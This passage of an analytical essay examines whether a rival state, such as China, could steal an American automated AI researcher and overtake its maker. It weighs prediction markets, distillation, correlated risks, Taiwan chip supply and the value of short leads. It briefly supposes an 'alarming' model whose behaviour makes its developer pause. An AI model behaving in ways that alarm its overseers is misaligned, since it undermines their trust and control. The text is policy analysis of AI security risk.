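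Nobody appears to have published a probability that a thief would steal an automated researcher and overtake its maker. Prediction markets cover parts of the question, but they use play money and have few traders. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* showed a 9 percent chance that the Chinese government would nationalise AI research. Another market on the site showed a 41 percent chance that a leading American developer would disclose a theft of weights before 2027, though one active trader estimated 18 percent.

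Multiplying 9 percent by 41 percent gives less than 4 percent, but this isn't the chance that China would steal a model and pool its chips. The markets run only to the end of 2026, a thief might succeed without the victim disclosing it, and Beijing would be more likely to pool its chips if it had something valuable to run on them.

### Whether distillation makes theft unnecessary

Critics can also argue that a rival has little reason to attempt a difficult theft when it can distil a model through ordinary access. According to CNAS (2026), once one Chinese company has distilled an American model, others can distil from that company's model.

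The Institute for Progress cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the American lead, which it puts at about eight months now. If that is right, distillation already closes nearly half of what would otherwise be a gap of about 15 months for Chinese developers. It also carries less risk than breaking into a data centre.

Cheap distillation is a strong argument against stealing a model that is already on sale, but a much weaker one against stealing an in-house automated researcher, which outsiders can't distil. Banerjee also treats this case as an exception. The Institute for Progress expects foreign governments to make stealing the weights a priority if an American company fully automates AI research. Until then, cheap distillation lowers the chance of theft, but it doesn't replace stealing an automated researcher, which is the theft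 that matters most for overtaking.

### When several conditions have the same cause

Suppose overtaking requires a theft, a pooled project and a victim that slows down, and each has a 20 percent chance. If these conditions are independent, the chance of all three is 0.8 percent. Defenders of the overtaking argument can reply that they are not independent.

Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a crisis, and each condition independently has a 70 percent chance in a crisis and a 7.5 percent chance otherwise. The overall chance of each condition is still 20 percent, but the chance of all three is now about 7 percent, almost nine times the 0.8 percent it would be if the conditions were unrelated. These probabilities are invented, but a common cause can make a combination of conditions far more likely than their separate probabilities suggest.

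An alarming American model could give a thief several of these advantages at once. Its abilities would make it more worth stealing, and Beijing might respond to them by bringing its companies together. The developer might stop because of how the model behaved. Mahmood argues that Americans should view China's distillation, theft, sabotage and steps towards nationalisation as a coordinated campaign. A government that planned these together would be more likely to attempt them at the same time, but it would still need enough chips, which coordination doesn't produce.

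Treating obstacles as separate when they share a cause can make rapid progress look less likely than it is, as happened in an older dispute over AI timelines. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that Aschenbrenner's forecast of artificial general intelligence by 2027 depended on several leaps of faith, which together made it very doubtful. Kannegieter's evidence included models' poor performance on abstract puzzles, five-digit arithmetic and small changes to computer code. These examples are now out of date, and better training helped with all of them at once.

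The connections can also work against the thief. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) expects the American government to discover the theft of Agent-2 within a month and help OpenBrain improve its security. A victim that learned of a theft that quickly could return to full speed well within the five to seven months OpenAI has in the example. It might also move chips away from customers or get more from the government. Pooling most of China's chips would be hard to hide, so it would make a long, unguarded slowdown by the victim less likely.

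A thief therefore benefits most if the victim slows down without knowing about the theft, as in the later variant of *AI 2027*. But Dean reports that security professionals at workshops strongly agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. Developers who share that expectation have reason to prepare for an undetected theft, for instance by limiting how long they slow down.

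A conflict over Taiwan would affect both sides' chips. In *AI 2027*, Chinese hawks urge action against the island because TSMC makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips. Cutting off that supply would not immediately put China ahead, since American companies would still have the chips they had already installed. On the rough totals for the end of 2026, OpenAI has about 2.4 million more H100 equivalents than China. If OpenAI got no new chips and Huawei kept producing about 400,000 H100 equivalents a year, the high estimate for 2026, China would need six years to close that gap. China could also lose access to its rented chips abroad and to the Taiwanese components in Huawei's chips. A blockade is therefore a more plausible way for China to win a long race than one that ends within months.

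### Whether a short lead matters

Some critics think overtaking would change little even if it happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* uses electricity as an example. Thomas Edison became rich, but America did not gain lasting dominance, and every developed country now has electricity. If AI is transformative in the same ordinary way, a thief that got ahead for a month would gain some sales and prestige. The Asia Society essay that denies AI has a clear finish line supports the same conclusion.

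Even for governments, some benefits of leading would take more than a month to obtain. Anthropic wants democracies to lead partly so that they can shape the rules and norms that govern AI. A thief that was ahead for a few weeks would have little time to shape them.

The opposing view depends on how fast AI is improving. At the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, a two-month lead is worth slightly less than four months of research without AI, but at the pace OpenBrain reaches in *AI 2027*, it is worth about four years. Officials in that story worry that a six-month lead in AI could let one country disable another's defences through cyberattacks. The lead would have to last long enough for the country to notice it, prepare an attack and carry it out before its rival caught up.

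A thief that finished slightly behind its victim could still threaten it. *AI-2027 Response* argues that a lead of a few months could make one model enormously more capable than another, but that the weaker model might still do catastrophic harm. In the table, OpenAI and the thief that can still see the victim's research both finish within seven weeks of their victims. A victim with so small a lead would have little time to test its final model, and neither side could be confident of stopping the other from using its model.
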